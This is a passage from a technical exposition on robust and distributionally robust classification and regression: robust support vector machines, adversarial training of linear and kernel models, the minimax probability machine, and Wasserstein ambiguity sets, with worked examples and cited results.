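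This robust classifier differs slightly from an ordinary support vector machine with a larger penalty, because its extra loss depends on how many emails are near or beyond the boundary, and that number changes with w and b. Take the classifier w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the three spam emails with margins 5, 0.4 and −1, whose losses are 0, 0.6 and 2. If each email may move by 0.5, every margin can fall by 2.5. The losses then become 0, 3.1 and 4.5, which raises the total from 2.6 to 7.6. The first email adds nothing because its margin is still above 1, and the other two add 2.5 each.

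### One budget for the whole training set

An adversary who can move every example by the full ε at the same time may be unrealistically strong, because noise in the data rarely pushes every example in its most harmful direction. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2009) instead limits the total change to the training set, and shows that the robust problem then reduces to an ordinary regularised support vector machine.

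Their theorem starts from a set S of perturbations for a single example, called an atomic uncertainty set. S contains the zero vector, and for every w the largest value of w·δ over S is finite and equal to the largest value of −w·δ. Balls and ellipsoids centred at the origin satisfy both conditions. An uncertainty set U for the whole training set consists of lists (δ₁, …, δ_N), with one perturbation for each example. U is a sublinear aggregated uncertainty set if it meets two conditions:

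- U contains every list in which one example moves by a member of S and the others stay where they are.
- Every list in U has the form (α₁δ₁, …, α_Nδ_N), where each δ_i is in S and the non-negative weights α_i sum to 1.

For instance, S may be the ball of radius c and U the set of lists whose norms sum to at most c. U may also be the smaller set of lists that move only one example, by at most c.

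Suppose that the data are non-separable, meaning that no linear classifier gets every training example right, and let r(w, b) be any function. The theorem states that minimising the worst case over U of

r(w, b) + Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i(w·(x_i − δ_i) + b))

is equivalent to minimising

r(w, b) + max over δ in S of w·δ + Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b)).

If S is a Euclidean ball of radius c, the middle term is c‖w‖. With r = 0, the robust problem has no explicit penalty, but it has the same solution as a support vector machine with the penalty c‖w‖. Dimitris Bertsimas and Apostolos Fertis found this equivalence independently.

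The proof fixes a classifier and compares its worst loss with its ordinary loss. Let M be the largest value of w·δ over S. Moving example i by α_iδ_i raises its hinge loss by at most α_iM, and the weights α_i sum to 1, so no list in U can raise the total loss by more than M. Moving one misclassified example alone by the δ in S that maximises w·δ raises the total loss by exactly M, because the example's hinge loss is already positive and any further fall in its margin adds the same amount to the loss. The two objectives are therefore equal for every classifier, so they have the same minimisers.

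For the three emails and a total budget of 0.5, M is 2.5. Spending the whole budget on the third email raises its loss from 2 to 4.5 and the total loss from 2.6 to 5.1. Spending it all on the second email, or dividing it between the second and third, gives the same total. Spending it on the first has no effect.

Because the penalty c‖w‖ and the hinge loss are both convex, replacing ‖w‖ with ‖w‖² gives the same family of solutions, though the coefficient matching a given c changes. A standard support vector machine solver is therefore enough. The smallest uncertainty set that treats the examples separately and contains all lists of perturbations with total norm c lets each example move by c. The norms of the N perturbations can then sum to Nc, so the penalty coefficient can be as large as Nc. Xu and colleagues use this to explain Trafalis and Gilbert's earlier finding that norm-regularised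 classifiers often outperform robust ones with separate uncertainty sets when the noise is random rather than adversarial.

The theorem also suggests how to choose the penalty. If the noise distribution is known, c can be chosen so that the total size of the noise is at most c with probability at least 95%. The regularised training loss is then an upper bound on the loss under the actual noise with at least that probability. If some features are noisier than others, an ellipsoid should replace the ball, which may explain why rescaling features to equal variance often helps.

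Xu and colleagues then used robustness to prove that support vector machines are consistent, meaning that their error approaches the lowest achievable error as the data grow. They treat the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set, and pair each test example with a training example of the same label within distance c. If the features are bounded, the share of examples that can be paired approaches 1 as the data grow. The average test loss is then at most the average training loss plus c‖w‖ and a term that shrinks to zero. Robustness over a Wasserstein ball of distributions also gives a norm penalty, by a different argument. *On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines* (Torkamani and Lowd, 2014) analyses robust versions of models that predict structured outputs. Its method outperformed non-robust models when the test distribution had drifted from the training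 distribution.

### Separable data and the largest safe radius

The proof needs an example with a margin of at most 1, where the hinge loss is already rising. If the data are not separable, every classifier has such an example. On separable data the result can fail. For example, suppose there is one feature, with a spam email at 2, a non-spam email at −2, and a total budget of c = 1. The classifier w = 1, b = 0 gives both emails a margin of 2, and the adversary can lower one of them only to 1, so the worst loss is 0. The regularised problem minimises |w| + 2·max(0, 1 − 2w) at b = 0, and its solution is w = 0.5, where the adversary can cause a loss of 0.5. The penalty c‖w‖ is still an upper bound on the loss the adversary can add, but the two problems no longer have the same solutions. Training data are usually separable when there are more features than examples.

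How far can every example of a separable training set move before no linear classifier separates all the possible positions? A classifier tolerates radius r if y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ r‖w‖ for every i. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not change the classifier, so the largest radius is the optimum of the SOCP

maximise r subject to ‖w‖ ≤ 1 and y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ r for every i.

The program that finds the largest perturbation radius a linear classifier can tolerate has one cone and N linear constraints. Its optimum is half the distance between the convex hulls of the two classes, or 0 if the classes are not separable. For spam emails at (2, 2) and (3, 1) and other emails at (0, 0) and (1, −1), the hulls are parallel segments 2.83 apart, so the largest radius is 1.41.

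Goberna, Jeyakumar and Li (2020), in *Calculating Radius of Robust Feasibility of Uncertain Linear Conic Programs*, treat a more general problem. They take any system of inequalities a_i·x + b_i ≤ 0 and let each whole vector (a_i, b_i) vary within a ball of radius r. The largest r for which a solution can exist is the optimum of the SOCP

minimise ‖(z, s)‖ subject to z = Σ λ_i a_i, s ≥ −Σ λ_i b_i, λ_i ≥ 0 and Σ λ_i = 1.

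For 2x ≤ 0 and −x − 3 ≤ 0, the radius is √2, and at that radius only x = −1 satisfies both inequalities for every allowed error. For the constraints y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 on the four emails, the formula gives a radius of only 0.82, because the ball also allows errors in the constant 1 that multiplies the intercept, even though that constant is known exactly in a training set. If the uncertain constraints form a second-order cone of dimension m, the paper gives only a lower and an upper bound on the radius, which differ by a factor of √(m−1) + 1.

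If ε is at or above the largest safe radius, every classifier has a positive worst-case loss on at least one example. But this does not determine a good ε for real data, which are often not separable. *Ensemble Methods for Robust Support Vector Machines using Integer Programming* calls finding the right radius the main problem, and describes the usual practice of normalising the data and using one radius for every example. Couellan and Jan use a validation set to choose the lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. An outer problem adjusts the lengths to reduce the hinge loss on the validation set, while an inner problem trains the robust classifier. In their earlier experiments, this gave lower robust error than the SOCP with a fixed ellipsoid on several public datasets, and the volume of the chosen ellipsoid grew with the variance of Gaussian noise added to the data.

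### Linear regression

In adversarially trained linear regression, the adversary may change the features x of each example by at most ε. This is robust least squares with rows that vary separately. If the target is y and the prediction is w·x (a constant feature can take the place of the intercept), the worst squared error is

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖)².

For other norms, the dual norm replaces ‖w‖. The absolute value matters, because without it the penalty would reduce the error on examples for which the prediction is too low. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proves that the average of these errors is convex in w for every ℓp ball with p ≥ 1. For the Euclidean norm, the SOCP is

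minimise τ subject to ‖s‖ ≤ τ, ‖w‖ ≤ t and |y_i − w·x_i| ≤ s_i − εt for every i.

Each absolute value becomes two linear constraints, so the problem has 2N linear constraints and two cones, of dimensions N + 1 and d + 1. For ℓ∞ perturbations, linear constraints replace the cone on w, but the squared loss still needs the cone of dimension N + 1.

For the two earlier examples, with feature 1 and targets 1 and 3, the least-squares solution is w = 2. When ε = 0.5, perturbations can raise both of its errors to 2, for a worst-case sum of squares of 8. Adversarial training gives w = 1.2, with worst-case errors of 0.8 and 2.4 and a sum of squares of 6.4.

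Multiplying out the square shows how this differs from ridge regression and the lasso. The average worst squared error is

mean squared error + 2ε‖w‖ × mean absolute error + ε²‖w‖².

Ridge regression has only the last of these penalties. The middle term here is larger when the model fits poorly and is zero when it fits perfectly. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) analyzed the consequences of this difference in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*.

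The solution of adversarial training can change abruptly as the radius ε varies. Take a single example with y = 1 and ‖x‖ = 1, for which the best w is a multiple αx. Adversarial training minimises |1 − α| + ε|α|, so it fits the example exactly for every ε below 1 and chooses w = 0 for every ε above 1. Ridge regression with penalty λ gives α = 1/(1 + λ), which is below 1 for every positive λ and approaches 1 as λ shrinks. In general, if there are more features than examples and X, the matrix with rows x_i, has full rank, many weight vectors fit the data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training selects one with the smallest dual norm for every positive ε up to a threshold that can be computed from the data. They confirmed this with 60 random Gaussian examples of 200 features, where the training error jumped to zero at the predicted radius. The solution w = 0 is optimal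 exactly when ε is at least the norm of Xᵀy divided by the ℓ1 norm of y.

Between these extremes the methods can be very close. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the penalty involves the ℓ1 norm and, like the lasso, sets many weights to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted adversarial training and the lasso to data on 442 diabetes patients, with ten variables such as age and blood pressure. The two sets of coefficients were almost indistinguishable as the strength of the penalty varied. Their theory explains this when the targets are positive, the features have mean zero, and w is small enough. No prediction then crosses its target, and any solution of adversarial training also solves a lasso problem for some penalty.

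A more useful difference between ℓ∞ adversarial training and the lasso is that a suitable perturbation radius ε does not depend on the noise level. Suppose the N targets are Xw* + e, where e is noise. The guarantee for the lasso requires a penalty above 3‖Xᵀe‖∞/N, which doubles when the noise doubles. The guarantee for adversarial training requires ε > 3‖Xᵀe‖∞/‖e‖₁, which stays the same because the numerator and denominator both double. For Gaussian noise and d bounded features, a suitable ε is proportional to √(log d/N). The penalty for the square-root lasso, which corresponds to separate bounds on the errors in each column of X, also does not depend on the noise level.

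Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues turned this into a default radius. They simulate many vectors e of Gaussian noise, calculate ‖Xᵀe‖∞/‖e‖₁ for each, and take the 95th percentile. They tested it by predicting a trait of wheat from genetic data on 504 lines. Without any tuning, adversarial training with the default radius did about as well as the lasso with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. Adversarial training had an R², the share of the variance in the targets that the model explains, of 0.35 (interquartile range 0.27 to 0.46), and the lasso had 0.38 (0.27 to 0.41).

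They also attacked the test data of seven other datasets with perturbations of radius 0.2. The table gives R² under attack, which is negative when a model does worse than always predicting the mean.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.18 | −0.37 |
| Diabetes | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Diamonds | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| House sales | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Pollution | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| US crime | 0.47 | 0.40 |
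| Wine | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Adversarial training did better on all seven, though only slightly on diamonds and house sales. Neither method used the attack radius to set its penalty, so the lasso might narrow the gap with a penalty chosen for attacked data. In their 2023 experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues also found that the best training radius is not always the attack radius. The norms should also match. If the model with the smallest Euclidean norm among those that fit the data faces an ℓ∞ attack, the bound on its extra error grows with √d.

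Later theory supports the ℓ∞ norm for problems in which few features matter. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024) recommends it when the true weights are known to be sparse. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) proposes a two-step version of adversarial training with this norm. If the features are independent standard normal variables and the radius shrinks at a suitable rate as the data grow, the two-step estimator has asymptotic variance σ²k, compared with σ²d for least squares, where σ² is the noise variance, k is the number of non-zero weights and d is the number of features. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, its variance is a hundred times smaller.

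### Kernels

A kernel method maps each input x to a vector φ(x) in a feature space, which may have infinitely many dimensions, and fits a linear model there. Training needs only the kernel k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), commonly the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²). The weight vector can be written as Σ_j a_jφ(x_j), and its length is √(a·Ka), where K is the N × N matrix of kernel values between training examples. Factoring K = FᵀF turns this length into ‖Fa‖, so a bound on it is a cone constraint of dimension at most N + 1, even if the feature space is infinite-dimensional.

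The same proof shows that Xu and colleagues' theorem also holds in feature space. A kernel support vector machine is therefore robust to perturbations of the vectors φ(x_i) whose total size is bounded, provided that the vectors are not separable. With a Gaussian kernel, distinct examples are always separable, so the penalty is only an upper bound on the loss that the perturbations can add.

But an adversary changes the email, not its feature vector. For the Gaussian kernel, changing x by δ moves φ(x) by √(2 − 2exp(−γ‖δ‖²)). With γ = 1, an input change of length 0.5 moves the feature vector by 0.67, so a model that tolerates every feature perturbation of that size also tolerates the input change. This argument needs a smooth kernel, so that small input changes cause small feature changes. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the kernel is 1 when its two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise,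 so any change to x, however small, moves φ(x) by √2. The trained model then gives the same prediction for every new input, and its test error stays at 50% however much training data it has.

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues claimed more for kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs and decrease with it. According to their Theorem 14, the largest score over an input ball of radius c equals the largest score over the corresponding feature ball. *Comment on "robustness and regularization of support vector machines"* (Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi, 2013) disproved this with a Gaussian kernel and the weight vector w = φ(x). The score at any input x′ is k(x, x′), which is at most 1, so no input perturbation can raise the score above 1. But an adversary in feature space can lengthen φ(x) in its own direction, which raises the score to 1.67 when γ = 1 and c = 0.5.

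The error in the proof is the assumption that the vectors φ(x′) come arbitrarily close to every point of the feature space. With a Gaussian kernel they all have length 1, so they cannot reach the longer vectors in the ball. One direction of the claim still holds, because the feature ball gives an upper bound on the effect of an input perturbation. No other result in the paper relies on the theorem.

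When each example has its own uncertainty set, the image of that set in feature space can be hard to describe. Couellan and Jan approximate the feature map φ with a finite list of random cosines and sines, bound how far a perturbation can move the resulting vector, and train with a norm penalty for each example. *A Novel Robust Optimization Model for Nonlinear Support Vector Machine* (2023) uses the penalty δ_i Σ_j √K_jj |u_j| for example i, where δ_i is the example's radius in feature space and the u_j are the model's coefficients. This penalty needs only linear constraints. By the triangle inequality, it is at least δ_i times the length of the weight vector, so it may be more cautious than the cone constraint.

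The regression formula also holds for kernel models. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) shows that the worst squared error over a ball of radius ε in feature space is (|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)², where f is the fitted function and ‖f‖ is the length of its weight vector. This is an upper bound on the worst error over the input changes that stay within the ball. Finding the worst input change exactly is intractable in general because it requires maximising a non-concave function. With a Gaussian kernel and γ = 1, a feature-space ball of radius 0.5 covers input changes up to a length of about 0.37. In experiments with smooth and non-smooth target functions, a default radius often performed about as well as kernel ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty.

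## What if only the mean and covariance of the data are known?

An uncertainty set treats likely and unlikely changes inside it alike. Sometimes we instead know the mean μ of the feature vector x and its covariance matrix Σ, whose diagonal holds the variance of each feature and whose other entries measure how pairs of features vary together. Many distributions share the same μ and Σ, and a cautious modeller may want a guarantee that covers all of them.

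In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a solution must hold for every distribution in a set called the ambiguity set. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. They call the set of all distributions with a given mean and covariance a Chebyshev ambiguity set, after Chebyshev's inequality.

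### Requiring a probability

Suppose that spam emails are random vectors with mean μ and covariance Σ, and that the classifier must recognise them with probability at least η:

Pr(w·x + b > 0) ≥ η for every distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ.

Only the score s = w·x + b matters here. Its mean is m = w·μ + b and its variance is w·Σw. Its standard deviation is σ = ‖Σ^(1/2)w‖, where Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric positive semidefinite square root of Σ, so σ is the length of a vector that is linear in w.

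How probable can a score of 0 or less be when m is positive? For any number u ≥ 0, such a score makes (m − s + u)² at least (m + u)². The mean of (m − s + u)² is σ² + u², and a non-negative quantity reaches a given threshold with probability at most its mean divided by the threshold. The probability is therefore at most (σ² + u²)/(m + u)². Choosing u = σ²/m makes this bound as small as possible:

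Pr(s ≤ 0) ≤ σ²/(σ² + m²).

This is the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also called Cantelli's inequality. No smaller bound is possible, because a score that equals 0 with probability σ²/(σ² + m²), and equals m + σ²/m otherwise, has mean m and variance σ². We can construct a distribution of emails with mean μ and covariance Σ that produces this score by starting at μ, moving along Σw to reach the required score, and adding independent noise in directions that leave the score unchanged.

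The classifier therefore meets the requirement exactly when m is positive and σ²/(σ² + m²) is at most 1 − η. Solving for m gives

w·μ + b ≥ γ‖Σ^(1/2)w‖, with γ = √(η/(1 − η)),

which is a second-order cone constraint. *Robust Chance Constrained Complex Zero-Sum Games* (2026) takes the same step for games with random constraints on complex numbers.

If we also know that the data are Gaussian, the score is normally distributed and is positive with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The constraint keeps its form, but γ becomes the normal quantile Φ⁻¹(η).

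| Required probability η | γ for any distribution | γ for a Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 9.95 | 2.33 |

For η below 0.5, the Gaussian γ is negative, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the constraint is no longer convex. The distribution-free γ is positive for every η.

Take the classifier w = (3, 4), b = −5, and let spam emails have mean (2, 1) and independent features with standard deviation 0.5. The score has mean 5 and standard deviation 2.5, so the classifier may miss up to 6.25/31.25 = 20% of spam. In the worst case, a fifth of the emails score 0 and the rest score 6.25. If the emails are Gaussian, the classifier misses only 2.3%.

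The constraint is also the robust counterpart for an ellipsoid centred at μ with shape Σ^(1/2) and radius γ. *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems* (El Ghaoui, 2002) compares the ellipsoidal, Gaussian and distribution-free constraints, which differ only in the multiplier. The ellipsoid need not contain a share η of the data, because points outside it can still lie on the correct side of the boundary. With two Gaussian features and η = 0.9, for example, the ellipsoid has radius 1.28 and contains only 56% of the probability.

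### The minimax probability machine

A classifier must deal with both classes. Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, in *Minimax Probability Machine*, looked for the hyperplane with the highest accuracy that holds for both classes under every distribution with the given moments. Let spam have mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and let other emails have mean μ₂ and covariance Σ₂. Write σ₁ and σ₂ for the standard deviations of the score in the two classes. The problem is to maximise η subject to

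w·μ₁ + b ≥ γσ₁ and −(w·μ₂ + b) ≥ γσ₂.

Since γ increases with η, we can maximise γ instead. This is not yet an SOCP, because γ multiplies σ₁ and σ₂, which depend on w. Adding the two constraints removes b and leaves w·(μ₁ − μ₂) ≥ γ(σ₁ + σ₂). A suitable b exists whenever this inequality holds. Scaling w changes both sides by the same factor, so we can set w·(μ₁ − μ₂) = 1, and the largest γ is then 1/(σ₁ + σ₂). The best w solves

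minimise √(w·Σ₁w) + √(w·Σ₂w) subject to w·(μ₁ − μ₂) = 1.

This is an SOCP with two cones of dimension d + 1. The intercept is b = γσ₁ − w·μ₁, and the guaranteed accuracy is η = γ²/(1 + γ²). The cone program depends on the N training examples only through their means and covariances, so its size does not grow with N.

For example, suppose the means are 4 apart and the covariances are I and 4I, where I is the identity matrix. The standard deviations are then 1 and 2 in every direction, and the objective is 3‖w‖. The shortest w that satisfies the constraint points along the line between the means and has length 1/4. The optimum is 3/4, so γ = 4/3 and the guaranteed accuracy is 64%. The boundary lies 1.33 from the first mean and 2.67 from the second. If both classes are Gaussian, γ still increases with η, so the best boundary is the same, but the accuracy is Φ(1.33), or 91%.

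Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002), in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, describe the solution geometrically using Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from a mean in standard deviations. The points within distance γ of each mean form an ellipsoid that grows with γ. The two ellipsoids first touch at the optimal γ, and the boundary is the plane that separates them there. In the example, they are balls of radius γ and 2γ, which touch when 3γ = 4.

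Fisher's discriminant analysis, a much older method, minimises σ₁² + σ₂² under the same constraint. This is a least-squares problem, but El Ghaoui notes that the method has no clear way to choose b and no clear probabilistic interpretation. The two methods choose the same direction when the classes have equal covariances. Lanckriet and colleagues also solved their problem by iterating least squares. Their algorithm uses the fact that, for any v > 0, the minimum of δ + v²/δ over positive δ is 2v, reached at δ = v. It sets one δ to the current σ₁ and another to the current σ₂, solves the resulting least-squares problem for w, and repeats until it converges to the global optimum.

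### Guaranteed and measured accuracy

Lanckriet and colleagues trained the machine on 90% of each of five datasets and tested it on the other 10%, averaging over 50 random splits. The table shows the results for linear boundaries. The third column gives the guarantee converted to Φ(γ), the accuracy to expect if both classes were Gaussian with the estimated moments.

| Dataset | Guaranteed | If Gaussian | Measured | Linear support vector machine |
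|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 80.2% | 98% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| Breast cancer | 84.4% | 99% | 97.2% | 92.6% |
| Ionosphere | 63.3% | 91% | 85.4% | 87.8% |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2% | 75% | 73.8% | 70.1% |
| Sonar | 62.4% | 90% | 75.1% | 75.9% |

The measured accuracy was always above the guarantee and below the Gaussian figure. The guarantee is of little use for Pima diabetes, since random guessing would be right half the time. The Gaussian figure is close to the measured accuracy for that dataset but 15 points too high for sonar. The machine was competitive with the linear support vector machine and more accurate on three of the five datasets.

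The method also works with kernels, and the program then has N unknown coefficients instead of d weights. With a Gaussian kernel, the guarantee for sonar rose to 87.1% and the measured accuracy to 89.8%. A support vector machine with the same type of kernel had an accuracy of 86.7%. On Pima diabetes the kernel hardly helped, and the guarantee was still only 33.0%.

The machine gives both classes the same guaranteed accuracy, which may not suit a filter that sees far more of one class. Maldonado, Carrasco and López (2019), in *Regularized minimax probability machine*, review versions that drop this condition. The minimum error minimax probability machine maximises the average of the two guarantees, weighted by class frequency. Solving it requires searching over one guarantee and optimising the other at each step. Saketha Nath and Bhattacharyya fix both guaranteed accuracies in advance and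 minimise ‖w‖. This problem is an ordinary SOCP because each γ is then a constant.

A more recent use is *algorithmic recourse*, which explains an automated decision by telling a person what to change to get a different one, such as approval for a loan. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) approximates a complicated classifier with a linear one, and relates this linear classifier to the minimax probability machine. It generates examples near the person's data, then estimates the moments of those the classifier accepts and of those it rejects.

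### Uncertain and missing inputs

Moments can also describe the uncertainty in a single example. Shivaswamy and colleagues give example i its own mean x̄_i and covariance Σ_i, and require its margin to reach 1 − ξ_i with probability η:

y_i(w·x̄_i + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i + γ‖Σ_i^(1/2)w‖.

This is the support vector machine with one ellipsoid per example, except that the required probability now determines the size of the ellipsoids. Assuming a Gaussian distribution makes the ellipsoids smaller but changes nothing else.

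When some features are missing, the moments come from the other emails in the same class. Expectation maximisation alternates between filling in the missing values and re-estimating the mean and covariance of the class. It replaces each missing feature with its expected value given the observed features, and Σ_i holds the remaining variance. Suppose two features of spam have means 2 and 1, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and an email has 3 for the first feature but is missing the second. The estimate is 1 + 0.8 × (3 − 2) = 1.8, and the remaining variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. With w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the score is 11.2 with a standard deviation of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. For η = 0.9, the constraint subtracts 7.2 from the score if the distribution is unknown and 3.1 if it is Gaussian, so the email has no loss in either case.

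Missing values in a test email are harder to fill in because the email's class is unknown. Shivaswamy and colleagues fill them in twice, once using each class's mean and covariance, and keep the version that lies more standard deviations from the boundary.

Their first experiment tested classifiers on distinguishing handwritten threes from eights. They deleted 75% of the pixels from half of the training images and from every test image, and averaged the results over ten random deletions. The robust classifier made fewer errors than a support vector machine trained on the filled-in images. They also used three smaller datasets (heart disease, ionosphere and sonar), deleting half the features from either 50% or 90% of the training examples and from every test example. With a suitable γ, the robust classifier's error rate was close to that of a classifier trained and tested on complete data.

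In these three experiments γ reached at most about 1.4, which corresponds to a probability of only 66% for an arbitrary distribution, or 92% for a Gaussian, so the benefit did not depend on a strong distribution-free guarantee. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had earlier found a marginal gain when half the examples were incomplete and a significant one when 90% were. However, their measure counts an example as an error if its ellipsoid crosses the boundary, which favours a method that trains on the same ellipsoids. The robust classifier's ordinary error did not rise as η increased.

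Regression needs a bound on errors in both directions. Shivaswamy and colleagues propose two constraints, each of which is sufficient but not necessary. The first limits the probability that the prediction moves by θ or more from its value at x̄_i. By the two-sided Chebyshev inequality, this probability is at most p if ‖Σ_i^(1/2)w‖ ≤ θ√p. The second limits the probability that the residual reaches r, and is satisfied if

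√(w·Σ_iw + (w·x̄_i + b − y_i)²) ≤ r√p.

The left side is the root mean square of the residual, and for p = 0.1 it must be at most 0.32r.

If one can sample from each example's distribution, the cones can be replaced by linear constraints that require the classifier to handle every sampled point. By a theorem of Calafiore and Campi, 717 samples are enough in a problem with 13 unknowns to keep the probability of violating a constraint below 10%, with 99% confidence. An ordinary support vector machine solver can then train the classifier, but the required number of samples grows in proportion to the number of unknowns.

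### Estimated moments

In practice the mean and covariance are estimated from data, so the guarantees above hold only if the estimates are exact. Large errors are likely when there are many features. If there are more features than examples, there is usually a direction in which all the training spam has one score and all the other training emails have another. Both estimated standard deviations in that direction are then zero, so the machine would report a guaranteed accuracy of 100%.

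El Ghaoui addresses this by allowing the moments to vary. Suppose the true mean is within ν standard deviations of the estimate in every direction, and the true covariance matrix differs from the estimate by a matrix of norm at most ρ. The largest possible variance of the score is then w·(Σ + ρI)w. The worst mean lowers the margin by a further ν standard deviations, so the constraint needs a multiplier of γ + ν. The same SOCP solves the robust problem after adding ρ to every diagonal entry of both covariance matrices. If its optimal multiplier is γ, the guaranteed accuracy is

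1 − 1/(1 + max(0, γ − ν)²).

For the two classes above, ρ = 0.1 changes the standard deviations to √1.1 and √4.1 and lowers γ from 1.33 to 1.30. With ν = 0.1 as well, the guarantee falls from 64% to 59%. Most of this drop comes from the error in the mean, which does not move the boundary.

Maldonado and colleagues add a penalty on ‖w‖² instead. This fixes the scale of w, so the step that removed the product of γ and σ no longer works, and the problem is not convex. They solve it with an interior-point method for nonlinear cone constraints and report that their method predicts better than the original machine on benchmark data.

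Other ambiguity sets bound the moments separately. Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye restrict the mean to an ellipsoid around its estimate and put an upper bound on the covariance. They showed how to choose the sizes of the ellipsoid and the bound from the number of samples so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence. *Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) uses the same kinds of bounds. It applies the one-sided Chebyshev inequality for fixed moments, then searches for the worst moments in the set. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025) instead restricts the expected values of chosen functions of the features and label to intervals around their estimates. The classifier minimises the worst error probability over all distributions that satisfy these limits, and its optimal weights are sparse. If the true distribution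 satisfies the limits, this worst case is an upper bound on the classifier's expected error.

### What more data cannot fix

As N grows, the estimates of the mean and covariance converge to the true values, but infinitely many distributions still share those values. Kuhn and colleagues consider this the main weakness of moment sets, since some of those distributions are implausible and could be ruled out with enough data. In the example with covariances I and 4I, the guarantee stays at 64% however many Gaussian samples we collect, although the classifier is right 91% of the time. The distribution that lowers accuracy to 64% gives the scores in each class only two values, with 36% of them exactly on the boundary. A histogram of the scores would show that the data look nothing like this. Sets based on a distance from the observed data avoid the problem because their radius can shrink as N grows.

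Moment sets can also lead to harder optimisation problems when the aim is to limit the expected loss instead of the probability of an error. For the hinge loss of a linear classifier, cones are still enough. Let r = 1 − s, where the score s has mean m and standard deviation σ. The hinge loss is (r + |r|)/2, and the mean of |r| is at most the square root of the mean of r². The worst expected loss is therefore

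½(1 − m + √(σ² + (1 − m)²)),

which some distribution attains. The square root is the length of the vector that lists Σ^(1/2)w and 1 − m, so the bound fits in an SOCP. For the spam emails with m = 5 and σ = 2.5, it is 0.36.

This works because the loss depends on a single score, but a classifier with ten classes has ten scores, and its loss is a maximum of several functions that vary in different directions. Kuhn and colleagues treat losses that are the largest of J quadratic or linear functions. They look for a quadratic function q(x) that is at least as large as the loss everywhere. The mean of q depends only on the mean and covariance of x, so it is an upper bound on the expected loss for every distribution in the set. The smallest such bound equals the worst expected loss if the covariance has no zero eigenvalue.

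The function q must lie above each of the J functions. This requires J matrices of coefficients, each of size d + 1, to be positive semidefinite, so the result is an SDP. Its unknowns include a symmetric d × d matrix, which has 307,720 distinct entries for images of 784 pixels. If the data must also lie in an ellipsoid, the S-lemma adds one unknown for each constraint, and even the hinge loss then leads to an SDP in general. Problems involving probabilities can also lead to an SDP. El Ghaoui notes that replacing the minimax probability machine's hyperplane with a quadratic boundary turns its second-order cone program into an SDP.

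## When does robustness to a Wasserstein ball of distributions give a cone program?

We can protect against every distribution close to the training data instead of fixing the mean and covariance. The empirical distribution gives probability 1/N to each of the N training examples. Its Wasserstein distance to another distribution is the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving probability, like reshaping a heap of earth.

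Let c(z, z′) be the cost of moving one unit of probability from z′ to z. A transport plan between two distributions is a joint distribution of pairs (z, z′) in which z follows one distribution and z′ follows the other. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is the lowest average of c(z, z′) that any plan achieves. The Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains all distributions within distance ε of the empirical one.

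For an email classifier, z consists of an email's features x and label y. Suppose c is the distance ‖x − x′‖ if the labels agree and infinite if they differ. In a training set of three emails, each has probability 1/3. Moving all of one email's probability a distance of 0.3 has transport cost 0.1, and so does moving a tenth of it a distance of 3. The ball of radius 0.1 therefore contains distributions in which every email changes slightly and others in which a small share of the probability moves far.

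According to Kuhn and colleagues, early work on Wasserstein balls assumed that the data could take only finitely many values. Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn were among those who removed this assumption in 2018.

### The duality theorem

The worst expected loss is a maximum over infinitely many distributions. The duality theorem turns it into a minimum over one number λ:

worst expected loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of λε + (1/N) Σ_i sup over z of [loss(z) − λc(z, z_i)].

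Here sup is the supremum, the smallest number that the expression never exceeds. We can think of λ as a penalty per unit of transport. An adversary would then move the probability of each example to the point where the loss minus the transport penalty is highest, so the problem splits into N separate ones, one per example. The term λε is this penalty rate multiplied by the adversary's transport budget.

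The upper bound in the theorem is easy to prove. Any distribution in the ball has a transport plan with cost at most ε. For any λ ≥ 0, the expected loss equals the average of loss(z) − λc(z, z′) under the plan, plus λ times the plan's cost. The first term is at most the average of the suprema, and the second is at most λε. It is harder to show that the best λ makes this bound an equality.

*Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (Chu, Lin and Toh, 2024) compares the conditions in several proofs. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn assumed that the cost is a norm, the possible data form a convex set, and the loss is the largest of finitely many concave functions. Blanchet and Murthy allowed more general costs, and losses with jumps, provided the loss takes the higher value at each jump. Gao and Kleywegt allowed still rougher losses but needed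 stronger conditions on the space of data. The hinge loss meets all these conditions on the loss because it is the larger of two linear functions of x.

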